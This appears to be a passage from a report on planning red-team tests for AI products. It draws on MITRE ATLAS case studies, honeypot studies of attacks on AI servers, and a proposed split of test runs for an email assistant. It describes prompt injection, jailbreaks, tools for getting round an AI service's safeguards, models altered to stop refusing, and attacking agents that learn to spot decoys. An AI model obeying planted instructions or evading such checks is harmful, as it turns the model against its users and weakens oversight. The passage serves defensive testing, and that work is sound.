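A company with little traffic can draw on public records of attacks. One of the best known is ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three grades of evidence for each technique. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used by an attacker in a real incident. Testers can use the grades to start with techniques that attackers have used. However, a single incident is enough for the highest grade, so the grades don't show how common a technique is.

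MITRE also labels each case study as an exercise or an incident. The July 2026 edition of MITRE ATLAS (2026) includes 39 case studies added since April 2025 (numbers 27 to 65), of which 28 are exercises and 11 are incidents.

The two groups also contain different kinds of attack. At least 13 of the 28 exercises involve prompt injection. Only two of the 11 incidents involve a planted prompt, and neither prompt worked. One was in prototype malware and failed against every model researchers tried it on. The other reached users of an Amazon coding tool, but a syntax error kept it from running. In the remaining incidents, attackers stole access keys, published malicious software packages and sold deepfake tools for getting past identity checks, among other things. One group, Storm-2139, did build tools to get round the safeguards on Microsoft's AI service, which it had entered using customers'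 exposed keys.

The number of case studies also doesn't measure the number of attacks, because one case study can cover many. One of the 11 incidents covers the altered phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, and another covers about 24,000 accounts that three Chinese companies used to copy Claude's abilities.

The word "incident" can also mislead. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) refers to "incidents" involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own devices, but the catalogue classes all four OpenClaw cases as exercises. An exercise can still reveal a danger outside the laboratory, because in one case 16 real users ran a researcher's poisoned add-on within eight hours of its publication.

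Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has begun to write playbooks for re-enacting attacks. The playbooks could save a small red team a lot of work. The first ones cover prompt injection against company chatbots, which resembles the exercises in the catalogue more than the incidents.

Other databases have a similar mix. Only about 110 of the 487 records in the registry that Kumar and colleagues compiled are observed attacks.

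Laboratories can also warn one another privately, as OpenAI did in the case of the Kenyan marketer. Private warnings can include details too dangerous to publish, such as the exact prompts, which makes them more useful to testers than public reports. Because the warnings are private, outsiders can't tell how many attacks the laboratories share or whether anyone turns them into tests.

### Decoys

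A decoy, often called a honeypot, is a fake system that no legitimate user has a reason to contact. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up four decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running AI models on a user's own machines. Over 84 days in the summer of 2026, the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

About 79 percent of the interactions were only requests for information about the server or its models. Some of these came from search engines that scan the whole internet, so the total isn't a count of attacks. The decoys also received about 56,000 requests to run a model. More than half were sums, probably sent to check whether a real model was answering. Just 19 contained harmful prompts, such as a request for a drug recipe.

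The more serious attempts mostly bypassed the model. Visitors tried to read password files and cloud keys, and to make the server mine cryptocurrency. They also asked the server 501 times to download models altered to stop refusing requests, which would make a jailbreak unnecessary. A red team that only wrote jailbreaks for such a server would miss most of these attempts.

The decoys' design probably influenced these results. They had no AI model behind them and gave either fixed replies or answers to very simple requests, so anyone who wanted real help would soon have left. They also had no inbox and no user whose agent a stranger could hijack, so it is unsurprising that Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection.

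A similar project, HIVE-AI, imitated five AI services and collected 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days. Its total isn't comparable with Elzer and colleagues' because they counted every interaction.

Decoys can also help detect attackers that are AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes servers with hidden instructions that an AI agent might obey and an ordinary hacking program would ignore. The researchers also timed the replies. In about three months, they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and 8 possible AI agents, or roughly one in a million. Attackers have used agents much more since 2024.

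Counting agents this way is getting harder because developers train models to ignore planted instructions. Agents can also learn to avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent that identified publicly available decoys 97 percent of the time when its prompt listed the signs to look for, and 19 percent of the time without the list. Careful attackers are therefore less likely to leave a record, so a test set built from decoys will contain too many careless ones.

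### Preparing for the last attack

One objection to all these methods is that testing against past attacks doesn't prepare a company for new ones. There is good evidence for this, since a few typos were enough to make the best of the old GPT-3.5 jailbreaks work again.

The usual reply is that testers can use an observed attack as a starting point. They can reword it, move it to another part of a page or aim it at another tool, as a real attacker would after a failure. The injections in *BrowseSafe++* rarely worked as recorded but usually worked after revision, so a recorded attack can be useful even if it hardly works any more.

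That reply holds better for new versions of old attacks than for new kinds of attack, because software that rewrites an attack tends to keep its technique, as AutoPI did. A test plan therefore also needs some attacks that aren't based on recorded ones.

### A test plan in three parts

Suppose a company that makes an email assistant can afford 10,000 test runs before each release. It might divide them like this:

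| Part | Runs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Observed attacks | 2,000 | 200 recorded attacks, each in 10 scenarios |
| Adapted attacks | 5,000 | 50 recorded attacks, each with up to 100 rewritten versions |
| Unseen kinds | 3,000 | 60 techniques missing from the records, each tried 50 times |

The observed attacks show whether old fixes still work. Some should also be new to the defences, so the company keeps the latest month's attacks out of its training data until the test is over. If 20 of the 2,000 runs succeed, the success rate before weighting is 1 percent. The company can then weight each attack by how often it appears in the logs to get a rough estimate of how often the attacks it currently detects would succeed.

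Adapted attacks get the largest share because rewriting takes many attempts and real attackers can do it with little effort. Suppose 30 of the 50 attacks, or 60 percent, eventually succeed. That rate is per attack, after up to 100 tries, while the 1 percent is per run, so a release report should give the two separately and not average them.

The search for unseen kinds of attack covers 60 techniques but tries each only 50 times. If 6 of them succeed at least once, the company has six new kinds of attack to fix, but it shouldn't assume that the other 54 are harmless. A technique that works 2 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of failing in all 50 tries.

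#### What should change the shares?

The 20/50/30 split is a judgement, which the company can correct using attacks that arrive after the release. Suppose its monitoring finds 100 distinct attacks in three months, of which 60 are copies of recorded ones, 35 are reworded versions and 5 are of a new kind. That seems to justify spending less than 30 percent on unseen kinds. *BrowseSafe++* also supports this, since most of its later injections were variations on known kinds.

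However, detectors trained on known attacks are likely to overlook new ones. The company should therefore also look at attacks it learned about from victims or other companies. If 4 of 20 such attacks are of a new kind, the share is 20 percent instead of 5. If the true share were 5 percent, a sample of 20 would include four or more new kinds by chance only about once in 60 times. The monitoring is therefore probably missing new kinds, and the company should search for more of them. It should leave researchers' demonstrations out of this count, because researchers prefer to publish new kinds of attacks.

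If the two shares are about equal, the company can move runs from unseen kinds of attack to adapted attacks. It should do the same if attackers get round each fix within days by rewording. If the last thousand rewritten versions exposed no new failures, those runs would be more useful elsewhere. If an update to the model makes old attacks work again, the company should replay more of them.

The company shouldn't divide its test runs only by how often each kind of attack appears in its records. If a new release lets the assistant make payments, the records will contain no attacks on that feature, yet a single successful one could be expensive. Before the release, the company should put more runs into kinds of attack it hasn't seen, then move some of them back once it has seen what attackers try.
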